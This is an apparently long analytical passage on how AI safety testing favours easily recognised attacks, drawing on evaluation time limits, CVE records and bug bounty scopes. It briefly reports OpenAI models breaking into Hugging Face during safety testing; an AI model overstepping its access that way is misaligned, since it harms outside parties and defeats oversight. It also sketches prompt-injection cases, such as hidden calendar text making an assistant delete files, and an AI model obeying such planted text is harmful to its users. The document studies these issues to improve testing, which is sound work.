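It also shows how a field can be biased even when no single tester is. Suppose that five firms each have 40 hours to test the same product, and each plans as if it were alone. Because 40 hours is below the 69-hour threshold, each firm rightly spends all its time on listed attacks. Together they spend 200 hours on listed attacks when 95 would have been best, and they prevent at most 98 units of harm instead of 126.

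*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in a laboratory experiment and in medical research. In the experiment, people chose among projects of unknown value. When the researchers revealed one attractive but second-rate project, participants earned less and made fewer breakthroughs, mainly because they left exploration to others. In research into the genetic causes of disease, diseases with promising early genetic targets were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases for which early efforts had failed. To test whether this link was causal, the researchers used the fact that genes shared with laboratory mice are cheaper to study, so scientists collect data on them first. Competition between researchers weakened the effect but did not remove it. The comparison with red-teaming is imperfect,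 since a red team that finds a second-rate flaw has still found a flaw worth fixing. But the study makes it harder to assume that a field will move beyond its most visible targets by itself.

### How short test periods had become

In the model, testers with a short budget should spend all of it on listed attacks, so how much time they get matters a good deal. The EU Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. Such evaluators rely on public benchmarks and shared prompts, and usually lack the time to design new methods,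 adapt old ones or rerun failed tests.

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting "just days instead of weeks" before a release. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model and quickly hit its usage limits. New tests had also become expensive. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, said that a harder version of one cybersecurity benchmark would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. The article does not give the number of testers who had lost time, so it is better evidence that some testing periods were very short than that such periods were typical.

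A single tester working eight-hour days has 40 hours in a week and 160 in four. In the first version of the model, the best plan spends about 73 of the 160 hours on unlisted harms but none of the 40. A developer that cuts the test period from four weeks to one can therefore remove the search for unlisted harms, even if every tester makes the best possible use of the time. Larger teams would reduce this effect, since ten people have 400 hours in a week, but they cannot shorten some tests, such as watching how a user's habits change over a month.

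Some outside testers have since gained better access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published in September, argues that outsiders should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, instead of receiving the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo's business is testing models, and it was already moving into such a role, so it has an interest in the idea. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase of embedded evaluations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says these fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. With more time, assessors can search for unlisted harms, but they could still spend it running the usual tests for longer.

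### The four premises

The argument that streetlight bias distorts AI safety testing has four premises:

1. Testers put their effort where they can recognise success.
2. How easily people can recognise a harm is a poor guide to how much damage to expect from it.
3. Readers take results on listed attacks as results on safety in general.
4. Moving some effort to unlisted harms would prevent more harm.

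If testers choose attacks by how recognisable they are, and recognisability is a poor guide to damage, then nobody is choosing what to test by expected harm. Choosing that way might not help, since the neglected harms might be impossible to find or not worth finding. The problem would persist if readers mistook the results for a general safety test, because a customer or regulator who thinks a product has passed one won't ask for another.

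### Whether effort follows recognisability

*The Field of AI Alignment*, a post by Wentworth, explains streetlight bias without assuming bad faith. One newcomer to AI safety takes on a hard problem, sees after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and moves to other work. Another picks an easier problem, produces something he can show, and keeps his funding. Funders can see the output but can hardly measure its effect on humanity's prospects. Over many careers, this fills the field with people working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. The post presents this as a model and doesn't test it on data.

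Commercial pressures also affect red-teaming. Outside testers need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles in September to guide outside assessors. Testers whose client has already named the areas it wants examined have little reason to propose others.

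The streetlight effect can arise within a single subject, such as bias in language models. Casper and colleagues point out that it is fairly easy to train a model not to insult a group of people, because anyone can spot an insult. Models with that training still describe different groups in subtly different words and concepts, which are much harder to detect.

All of this concerns work that outsiders can see, but much testing is private. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with testers, who sign non-disclosure agreements, treat what they learn from unreleased models as confidential, and submit their papers to OpenAI for approval. The company also says it consults a network of physicians and a council on well-being about users' mental health. It could have studied emotional dependence on its chatbot at length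 without publishing the results.

The objection is a good one, and public vulnerability records, bounty rules and benchmarks do not provide enough evidence to answer it for work inside the companies. A developer's unpublished work might be a long study of dependence or another thousand hours of jailbreaks. Time sheets would settle the matter. Several developers could let a trusted outsider add up the hours that their staff and contractors spent on each kind of harm. If the share spent on gradual or diffuse harms was in proportion to the damage they are estimated to cause, the premise of the streetlight argument would be false. The embedded assessors are better placed to ask for those figures than anyone before them.

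### Whether the worst harms are the easiest to recognise

The properties that make an attack nameable don't measure the damage it does, as the hijacked Twitter bot showed. But testers do put effort into severe risks, and their lists already include the gravest ones, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-5 for its ability to plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. Judging advice on biological weapons is difficult, but developers pay experts to do it because the stakes are so high. If one engineered epidemic could do more damage than all the bad advice chatbots will ever give, testers should concentrate on preventing it.

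This refutes the strong claim that recognisability alone determines what testers examine, but not the weaker claim that it has too much influence once testers have dealt with a few catastrophic risks. The bias can also affect how testers examine a listed risk. For biology, OpenAI used a fixed benchmark of virology questions, and also asked experts to work through their own scenarios from start to finish and rate how much the model would help a novice. The expert exercise is closer to the real danger, but it is slower and depends on judgement, so a tester with three days will probably run the benchmark.

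Cybersecurity is a harsher example, because testers were looking for a named risk at the wrong stage. While undergoing safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Cyberattacks were on every major list of risks by then. Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

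The preamble to the EU Code, published by the European Commission, supports both sides of this dispute. It calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, which favors concentrating on catastrophe, but also for precaution about risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the available data, which favors looking further. The model gives a rough way to weigh the two. Suppose a team with 200 hours doesn't know whether unlisted harms are as severe as listed ones or ten times milder. Compared with testing only listed attacks, splitting the time 95 to 105 gains 28 units if the harms are equally severe and loses about 9 if the unlisted ones are milder, so the split is worth making if the team puts the chance of equal severity above roughly one in four.

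Better estimates of damage would replace that guess. Researchers could compare how recognisable each kind of harm is with how much loss it has caused, using hospital records, consumer complaints and court claims rather than AI incident databases, which over-represent harms that are easy to recognise. Past losses are a poor guide to catastrophes that have not happened, so for those researchers would have to rely on expert forecasts.

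### Whether readers take the results too broadly

AI companies increasingly use outside evaluations to show governments and others that their models are safe enough to release, according to Charnock and colleagues. The evaluations they discuss test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons. A minister who hears that a model passed may not know that nobody tested, for example, its effect on lonely teenagers.

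Developers can fairly reply that they state the limits of their tests. OpenAI names the risk areas that outsiders examined and describes the assessments as additional evidence about particular claims. It never claims that a good result on a cyberattack test shows that a product is safe for children.

However, the limits are usually in a long technical document, while people hear about the good result through headlines and sales presentations, which invites the misreading that CSET warned about. Regulations can also allow one model's result to be applied to another. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the EU Code requires companies to use outside evaluators unless a model is "already proven comparably safe" or they cannot find any after reasonable efforts. If testers never looked for some harm in the older model, a company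 that relies on the comparison may skip outside testing of the newer one, and the harm may remain untested. This is a limited case of over-reading, since the exemption concerns large-scale risks and nobody has to read it as a verdict on safety in general.

The premise is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal, and a cheap experiment could test it. Researchers could ask several hundred people who buy or regulate AI systems how likely a product is to make its users dependent on it. Half would first read good test results on prompt injection and weapons advice, which have no bearing on the question. If those readers gave lower estimates than the others, the premise would hold. A third group could read the same results with the limits stated at the top. If their estimates matched those of people who had read no results, developers could solve most of the problem by moving the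 limits to the top of their reports.

### Whether moving effort would prevent more harm

Even if the other premises are true, it may be better to look for subtle harms after release. Millions of users will produce evidence that no laboratory can, and a developer can change a model on its own servers in a day. OpenAI, for example, could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o. It is therefore reasonable to use the limited time before release to test for harms that can't be undone, such as the spread of a pathogen.

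The model can account for monitoring after release. Suppose this monitoring would avert 90% of the damage from unlisted harms without any earlier testing. Testing before release could then prevent only the remaining 10 units of damage, as if the harms were ten times milder. A developer with monitoring that good should spend nearly all of its 200 hours on listed attacks.

But somebody has to notice a harm before anyone can fix it, and the features that make a harm hard to test also make it hard to notice in use, because no single conversation looks bad enough to report. Suppose a flaw does one unit of damage a week. If complaints lead to a fix in two weeks, the total damage is 2 units, and searching for the flaw before release would probably have been a waste. If nobody notices the flaw for two years, the total is 104 units. Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery because it was blatant,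 but they might never have complained about a model that had always flattered them slightly.

Casper and colleagues use the space shuttle Challenger to warn against taking reassurance from a record without disasters. Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before the 1986 launch that destroyed it, and those successes helped engineers to discount warnings. The case shows that a period without visible trouble is weak evidence of safety, and a plan to repair problems after release relies on such evidence. It doesn't illustrate how slow harms escape attention, because Challenger failed suddenly and publicly.

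Testers may also be unable to find unlisted harms at all. The model's rate of 0.005 is invented, and nobody has measured the true rate, although the argument depends on it more than on any other number. If the true rate is 0.001, the best split gains only 2 units over testing listed attacks alone, and a small error elsewhere could erase that gain.

A trial could test whether streetlight bias distorts safety testing. Red teams of similar skill would be split at random. Half would work from a catalogue of attacks, and half would get the product, information about its users and the freedom to test whatever they chose. A panel that didn't know which team had found each flaw would estimate the damage it could have caused, and the developer would fix the flaws so that researchers could check whether harm fell. The trial should be repeated with different time limits, perhaps 40, 200 and 1,000 hours.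 If streetlight bias is real, the catalogue teams should do better than the others at the shortest limit and worse at the longer ones. If they do better at every limit, testers are right to keep working from catalogues.

Evidence about repair after release would be easier to collect. For each subtle harm that developers have corrected, researchers could work out how long the public used the system before the correction. A typical delay of a few weeks would favour waiting for users to reveal the problem, while a delay of years would favour looking earlier. Even a figure of years would be too low, because it leaves out harms that nobody has noticed yet.

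## What CVE records include and leave out

Most AI testing happens in private, but anyone can download the CVE list, the public register of individual software flaws. The list is therefore one of the few places where an outsider might notice if people mainly find flaws that are easy to recognise. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports 397,187 published records as of 28 October 2026. A record gives the flaw's number, the organisation that issued it, the affected vendor and products, and links to advisories and fixes. But the rules for these records were written for software defects, which limits what the list can show about AI.

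### Who can issue a record, and for what

More than 530 organisations may issue CVE numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Many, such as Microsoft and Huawei, make the products whose flaws they number. Others are security researchers, open-source foundations and companies that run bug bounties. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the issuer closest to the product, usually its maker, the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that issuer declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether the flaw is real and, if so, have another issuer assign the number. A company therefore cannot keep a public flaw off the CVE list by ignoring it, though it has more control over unpublished flaws.

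The CVE rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". This means an attacker can read something private, change something without permission or stop the system from working. The definition also covers behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy. An issuer should assign a number if it has reasonable evidence of such a weakness, expects the weakness to become public and is responsible for that kind of product. It cannot refuse merely because the product uses AI.

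These rules favour flaws that have a product, a version and a fix, though not all to the same degree. The definition requires a product. Versions matter because customers use the list to check whether they are running affected software. The rules tell issuers to assign numbers whether or not a fix exists, but in practice vendors usually publish the record together with a fix. Issuers also use fixes to decide how many numbers to assign. Two problems that could be fixed separately should get two numbers, but an issuer that is unsure whether they are separate should assign only one. It is hard to say how many records a harm should have if no particular repair would end it.

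Data theft through prompt injection fits the definition because it breaches confidentiality in a particular product. A chatbot that flatters a lonely user for six months does not, since it leaks nothing, alters no data and stays online. Whether jailbreaks fit is less clear. The rules advise issuers not to count ways of evading detection as vulnerabilities, unless the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. Applied to an AI safety filter, that advice would exclude many jailbreaks.

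The rules allow issuers to decide that social or technical change has created a new kind of flaw, as happened when faster computers made old encryption insecure and when people stopped accepting products that sent data unencrypted. Some AI failures could enter the list this way, provided an issuer judges that they breach security.

Once a record is public, it also appears in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. In a process they call enrichment, NIST's analysts add a severity score, a weakness type from the CWE list and details of the affected products. Researchers use these labels to sort flaws by type and severity. The impact part of the severity score covers only damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, so discriminatory hiring advice would score zero for impact even if it harmed many applicants.

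### Four biases in the counts

In a 2013 talk at the Black Hat security conference, *Buying Into the Bias*, Steve Christey and Brian Martin, who each helped run a vulnerability database, argued that people draw conclusions from vulnerability counts that the data cannot support. They described four biases. Recent data and the current rules provide an example of each.

Selection bias comes from what researchers choose to examine. Mosk's study follows 13 large US organisations and compares them with other firms. Before April 2026, a third of the records outside those 13 came from three issuers that specialise in small web applications and plugins for WordPress, a program for building websites. Most flaws in such products are injection flaws, such as SQL injection. Injection therefore looks more common in software generally than it would if those issuers specialised in something else.

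Publication bias comes from what people decide to disclose. Several Russian vendors, including Astra Linux and Postgres Professional, had no CVE records between January 2024 and October 2026, even though they publish their software's flaws in a Russian government database.

Abstraction bias comes from how issuers divide problems into records. If 50 products are vulnerable because they share the same faulty code, the rules allow only one record. If 50 programmers make the same mistake independently, issuers should create 50 records, even though the two cases could put the same number of customers at risk.

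Measurement bias comes from errors in what people record about a flaw, such as whether anyone has exploited it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of exploited flaws that focuses on threats to US government networks. Mosk found that it listed 72% of the exploited flaws in the 13 US organisations' products but only 6% of those in Chinese firms' products. Anyone using only that catalogue would conclude that attackers rarely exploit flaws in Chinese products. Adding a broader catalogue shows that attackers had exploited 1.6% of the Chinese firms' published flaws and 2.4% of the US organisations'.

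### How many records concern AI

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, classified about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 using AI agents, some of which proposed labels while others criticised them. The agents sorted the records into those unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain (the software and other components used to build AI systems) and attacks on AI itself. About 1.57% of the records, roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Two thirds of these, 1.05% of the total, were traditional flaws in the supply chain. The other 0.52%, about 670 records, involved attacks on AI, and issuers began to publish more of these from 2024.

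We would expect these percentages if familiar defects enter the list more easily than new ones, even in AI products. But AI products also contain a lot of ordinary code with ordinary flaws, which could produce the same pattern, so the percentages alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Maugeri then mapped the attacks on AI to the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Its categories include attempts to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output, extract private information, misuse it or compromise its supply chain. Some categories were under-represented, and Maugeri called for more research on them and for more detailed records. Having few records in a category is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. The CVE rules alone would tend to keep the number of misuse records low, for example, because a model that gives a stranger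 weapons advice has not exposed its owner's data or stopped working. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) argues that overlaps in the NIST taxonomy make it hard for practitioners to use, and adds attacks the taxonomy does not cover, such as adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains a model further for a harmful purpose.

Such small percentages are also sensitive to classifier errors. If the classifier wrongly labelled 0.5% of the other records as attacks on AI, it would add about 640 false cases, almost as many as the total it reported. Missed cases would make the figure too low, and they are likely when records are short and vague. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research showing that language models are better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing its exact weakness type, often picking the right family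 of weaknesses but the wrong type within it. Okeke's models classified code, not CVE records, but the result is a reason to trust the split between AI and non-AI records more than the finer categories.

The definition of an AI flaw may affect the count even more than the classifier does. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by the security company Trend Micro, counted 2,130 AI-related flaws disclosed in 2025 alone, slightly more than Maugeri's total for 2021 to 2025. A reader could cite either figure in good faith, but the two give quite different impressions of how common AI flaws are.

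### The flood of 2026 and the response to it

In Mosk's data, new records averaged about 3,800 a month from January 2024 to March 2026 and more than 10,000 a month from April to October 2026. In February, FIRST, an international association of security teams, had forecast 50,000 for the whole year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). AI tools that find flaws explain at least part of the rise. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security told the July forum that more organisations are also reporting flaws, and that the list's growth should not cause panic because CVE exists to name flaws.

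Some of the people who check the reports also told the forum that they were receiving ten times as many as before, with many duplicates and false alarms. Some AI-written reports cited files and functions that did not exist in the software. Obviously wrong reports were becoming rarer, but polished reports could still be wrong, and those took longer to dismiss.

NIST had fallen behind well before this, with a backlog building since early 2024. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The agency enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not catch up. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would enrich only records that met certain priority criteria. The criteria favour software that the US government defines as critical, and NIST has always prioritised flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Other records stay in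 the database with the label "lowest priority", and users can email NIST to request enrichment. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the issuer had already provided one.

This is a reasonable way to divide limited time, since it depends on how much damage a flaw might do rather than how easy the flaw is to describe. NIST concedes that the criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. One possible reason is that an exploit counts only after somebody notices it.

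The change also makes statistics about kinds of flaw less dependable. Records outside the priority groups now have only the labels that their issuer or CISA provided, and some have none. Even after using those sources to fill gaps, Mosk had no weakness type for 5.8% of records published between January 2024 and September 2026. Some details also reach the NVD late. On 10 September, only 71% of the newest records for the 13 US organisations had details of the affected products in the NVD. By 28 October, the figure was 93%. Two researchers who downloaded the database seven weeks apart could therefore get different results for the same flaws.

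The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out how leading AI developers could issue CVE numbers for flaws that their models find. It describes a six-month trial followed by a review. Participants must supply reproducible evidence, have a human validate each finding, identify the product and its affected versions, and give a complete weakness type. They should also propose a fix where feasible. If the product's maker issues its own CVE numbers, the AI developer must let the maker assign the number. Other makers get 72 hours to arrange a number through an issuer of their choice.

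These conditions should keep out many of the bogus reports that participants in the forum complained about. But they also require most of the properties that make an attack nameable. The weakness type could be a problem for really new flaws, because a developer might reproduce one perfectly and find no type that fits it. Prompt injection didn't get its own entry for more than two years. In the meantime, an issuer can choose a broader type, since the CWE list has entries at several levels of generality. The flaw then gets its number, but counts by type will include it as another example of an old problem.

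### Whether AI finds new kinds of flaw

Security researchers who work with AI have had a good reason to start with memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. These flaws often crash the program, so a model can confirm a suspected one with almost no effort. Anthropic's researchers, whom Mosk quotes, said they had focused on such flaws "because they can be validated with relative ease". If researchers kept using AI this way, they would fill the CVE list with more and more of the flaws that are easiest to check.

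Project Glasswing provides a test. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US organisations, itself included, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at finding software flaws than any available to the public. Mosk compared 13 of them, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms barred from using the model. Over the six months after the launch, the number of flaws published by the 13 roughly doubled relative to the Chinese firms. The table shows the estimated rise by type of flaw. The first two rows divide flaws one way and the last two another, so the two pairs overlap.

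| Kind of flaw | Published per organisation per month before the launch | Estimated rise relative to Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety flaws | 8.4 | About 90% |
| All other flaws | 20.0 | About 115% |
| Flaws that an automatic test can confirm | 12.9 | About 130% |
| Flaws that no automatic test can confirm | 15.5 | About 105% |

The flaws in the last row include missing permission checks and broken login systems, which a tester can recognise only by understanding how the software is supposed to behave. These flaws rose about as much as those a machine can check, and the differences between the rows are well within the margin of error. The size of the increase is less certain. Chinese firms are smaller and disclose flaws under stricter rules, and a comparison that ended in May, with 26 large firms from other countries, gives a rise of only about 40%. Still, AI does not seem to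 have concentrated the search on the flaws that are easiest to confirm, which is evidence against the streetlight argument within software security.

The table can't show whether AI found new kinds of flaw, because every row is a group of existing weakness types. If the model had discovered something without precedent, the issuer would have filed it under an old type or given it none, and it would not stand out. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from 95 flaws that the company AISLE credits to its AI systems, has the same limitation. The flaws span 39 weakness types, but the five most common, led by cross-site scripting and SQL injection, account for 38 of the 95. *HoF-Bench* also selected its cases partly for convenience, so the mix may not represent everything the systems found.

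The published flaws may also differ from the ones that AI discovered. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra published flaws a month. If vendors first publish the flaws that they know how to fix and label, the published flaws will look more conventional than the full set that AI found.

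To get closer to an answer, researchers could count the distinct weakness types each organisation published before and after the launch. They would need samples of equal size, because 600 records will contain more types than 60 by chance alone. Security experts who didn't know the records' dates could then read a sample of those with broad or missing types and judge which described something new. If the later records contained no more new kinds of flaw than the earlier ones, AI would mostly be helping people search more thoroughly for familiar flaws.

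Outside researchers had no access to the model, and those who searched the 13 organisations' code faced much stronger competition after the launch. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, though part of the fall may continue an earlier trend. The same researcher reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other vendors outside China. Researchers did not clearly shift away from memory-safety flaws, so they seem to have responded to the competition by looking for much the same kinds of flaws in different products.

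### A list of defects

It may be unfair to expect any of this from CVE. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that the system exists to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", while bias, memorised training data and susceptibility to hostile prompts are statistical properties of models in general. It compares these to SQL injection, where the database answers queries as designed and the fault lies in the application that passes on an attacker's text. In NVIDIA's view, a flaw in a model should get a CVE number only if it is specific to that model, so that the number helps users find and repair it. The one likely exception is a model that an attacker has corrupted during training, since people can identify and replace that specific file.

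NVIDIA sells AI products and has an interest in keeping them off a list of flaws, but the argument is sound within limits. A hospital's security staff use CVE records to decide what to patch. A record warning that chatbots can make people dependent would give them no patch to install, and thousands of such records would bury the ones they need. According to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the CVE Program's working group on AI similarly found that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. The group has drafted guidance on when flaws such as prompt injection should get a CVE number.

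Some cases will remain hard to classify. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) say in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, published by the research organisation RAND, that clear standards are still needed for classifying weaknesses specific to AI and fitting them into existing systems. Better standards would help with attacks on AI that breach security in an unfamiliar way. The CVE list would still leave out biased hiring advice and flattery, which is not a fault in the list.

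The CVE list includes only flaws that somebody looked for, found and published, so it can't show everything that is wrong with software or AI. Google published about 70 flaws a month before Glasswing and 671 a month from June to September 2026. The increase came from a much better way of finding flaws rather than a matching rise in danger, and Mosk found no clear change in the number of flaws that attackers exploited across the 13 organisations. Maugeri's 0.52% is likewise a share of published product defects, which makes it very weak evidence of how much harm AI does. An AI product with no CVE records may just be one that nobody has examined.

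## What bug bounties pay for

People are more likely to examine an AI product if someone will pay for what they find. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws that fall within a published scope. Google paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The CVE rules cover only security flaws in products, but each company writes its own bounty scope and could pay for reports of any kind of harm. The scopes are therefore fairly direct evidence of what companies want outsiders to look for.

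### From report to payment

According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme Google launched in October 2025 covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information or steal a model's parameters. A bounty hunter would qualify if she found that hidden text in a calendar invitation could make Google's AI assistant delete the recipient's files, but not if she only got the assistant to write something offensive in her own chat.

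Next, she has to show that the attack works. Google expects hunters to verify a flaw and explain the threat in plain language, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Hunters usually send a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that an engineer can repeat. Under its public bounty policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic refuses to pay for a report too vague for its staff to reproduce the problem. OpenAI pays extra for high-quality reports. It says that a reliable proof of concept isolates the bug and shows when an attacker could use it (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

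The company then grades the flaw. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products until October 2025, based the grade on an attack's impact and probability. A flaw rated high on both could earn up to $13,337, a flaw rated high on one and low on the other earned $1,337, and a flaw rated low on both earned only a public credit. Impact included the number of users at risk, so a widespread harm could score well if it was in scope. The newer AI programme bases rewards on the type of damage and the product. Changing a victim's account through a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini app earns up to $20,000, and the same attack on a less central product earns up to $15,000. Bonuses can raise the total to $30,000.

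Finally, a hunter gets paid only if nobody else found the flaw first. Anthropic pays for the first reproducible report of a flaw and treats several flaws with the same underlying cause as one. Google's older rules excluded any issue that the company already knew about. Such rules stop companies from paying twice, but they fit gradual harms poorly. Every large developer already knows that its models can flatter people, so it might tell a hunter who documented the damage that the issue was not new.

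### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, drawn from lists by the market research firm Gartner. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the companies (36%). Another 40% ran paid bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave just a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that develop their own models, about half did.

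The researchers then counted how often the policies put each kind of AI flaw in or out of scope. The table shows six of the 18 kinds.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the attacker should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the attacker has no permission for | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

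The numbers are small but safer to use than the paper's percentages, because the paper gives the acceptance rate for harmful output as 45% in one place and 42% in another.

An attack evidently needs more than a name to be in scope. Prompt injection and jailbreaking are both familiar attacks listed in the main catalogues, yet most policies that mention prompt injection accept it and most that mention jailbreaking don't. Google's explanation is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix completely. Vendors are most willing to accept flaws they can describe as ordinary security breaches, whatever technique the attacker used.

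Harmful output looks almost evenly split, but the category includes software faults as well as harmful content. Glean, which makes workplace search software, accepts reports of "insecure output handling", a fault in which an application passes on a model's output without checking it. Some of the ten acceptances may therefore have nothing to do with insults, discrimination or bad advice.

Once AI flaws are in scope, bounties usually pay at least as much for them as for other flaws. Of the 33 bounties that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 offered the same amounts, nine generally offered more and four offered less. The bounties differ mainly in which AI flaws they accept.

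Catalogues also influence what hunters report. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which host bounties for other companies, have added the OWASP list to the categories hunters can choose from when submitting a report. This makes it easier to report prompt injection to a vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI, but it does little to help someone who finds a harm that isn't on the list.

### The reasons for refusal

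Some vendors explained why they exclude certain AI flaws. Piao and colleagues grouped the explanations, and the last column of the table compares each with the four properties of a nameable attack.

| Reason given | Vendors | Property that the flaw lacks |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrable impact | 8 | Partly recognisability |
| The model is behaving as expected | 7 | Partly recognisability |
| Nobody can reproduce it consistently | 5 | Repeatability |
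| The risk is low | 4 | None |
| Nobody can patch it | 2 | An owner who can fix it |

Only seven of the 26 complaints, those about reproduction and patching, match a property exactly. The 15 in the top two rows are harder to place. If a vendor calls a behaviour expected, the vendor and the hunter have not agreed on what counts as a failure, so an outside judge cannot recognise success. But Asana, which makes project management software, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact". That would rule out an insult that anyone could recognise in the transcript, because it falls outside the vendor's idea of what a bounty is for. The other four complaints, about low risk, reflect ordinary prioritising.

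No vendor in the study refused a flaw just because it was spread over many conversations. OpenAI came closest, describing misinformation and similar problems as "not standalone vulnerabilities". Hunters may seldom report flaws of this kind, since vendors ask in their forms for steps that an engineer can follow.

### Scopes compared with incidents

The study also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved 47 of the vendors. Content safety problems made up 41% of the incidents (26% discrimination and toxic content, 15% misinformation), but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft covered model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) at length in their policies, though together these made up less than 10% of the incidents.

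The gap between bounty scopes and incidents is real, but comparing 41% with 5% overstates it. The 5% is a share of all 264 vendors, most of which do not mention AI. On the same basis, only about 3% explicitly accept AI flaws that expose data, but ordinary security terms already cover data theft. For example, the policy for Cursor, an AI coding tool, doesn't mention AI, yet the company patched a flaw that let attackers run their own code through prompt injection. Standard security terms don't cover discriminatory answers, however.

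The incident database is also biased towards visible and newsworthy events because it relies heavily on media reports and public submissions. Misinformation is designed to attract attention and often concerns politics, so journalists are more likely to cover it. Companies can fix security flaws quietly, and some attackers escape notice. The 41% is a share of known incidents and doesn't measure the share of damage, since a silly chatbot answer counts as much as a wrongful arrest. Slow harms are probably under-represented too, because they rarely produce a single event that newspapers can report.

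Scopes have also lagged behind research on attacks that threaten the vendors' own property. In 2016, academics published the first attack that copied a model by querying it. In 2023, Google and Microsoft became the first vendors to state that such attacks were in scope. Vendors may have accepted reports earlier under general terms, and the study had no access to private bounties or internal testing.

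### OpenAI's public and private safety bounties

OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that "pose meaningful abuse and safety risks" without being security vulnerabilities. It seems to be what critics of narrow bounties had asked for, but it excludes jailbreaks. The programme covers attacks in which hostile text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak data, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. It also covers harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways round its account restrictions. Hunters can report other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", and OpenAI decides case by case whether to pay.

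OpenAI's rules limit its bug bounty programme to flaws that an engineer can repair. OpenAI says it rewards bug fixes and cannot reward "requests for general product improvements", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a top reward of $7,500 for a severe and consistently reproducible issue with clear recommendations for fixing it. A researcher who showed that ChatGPT makes some lonely users more isolated would struggle to name a discrete step that would prevent this harm.

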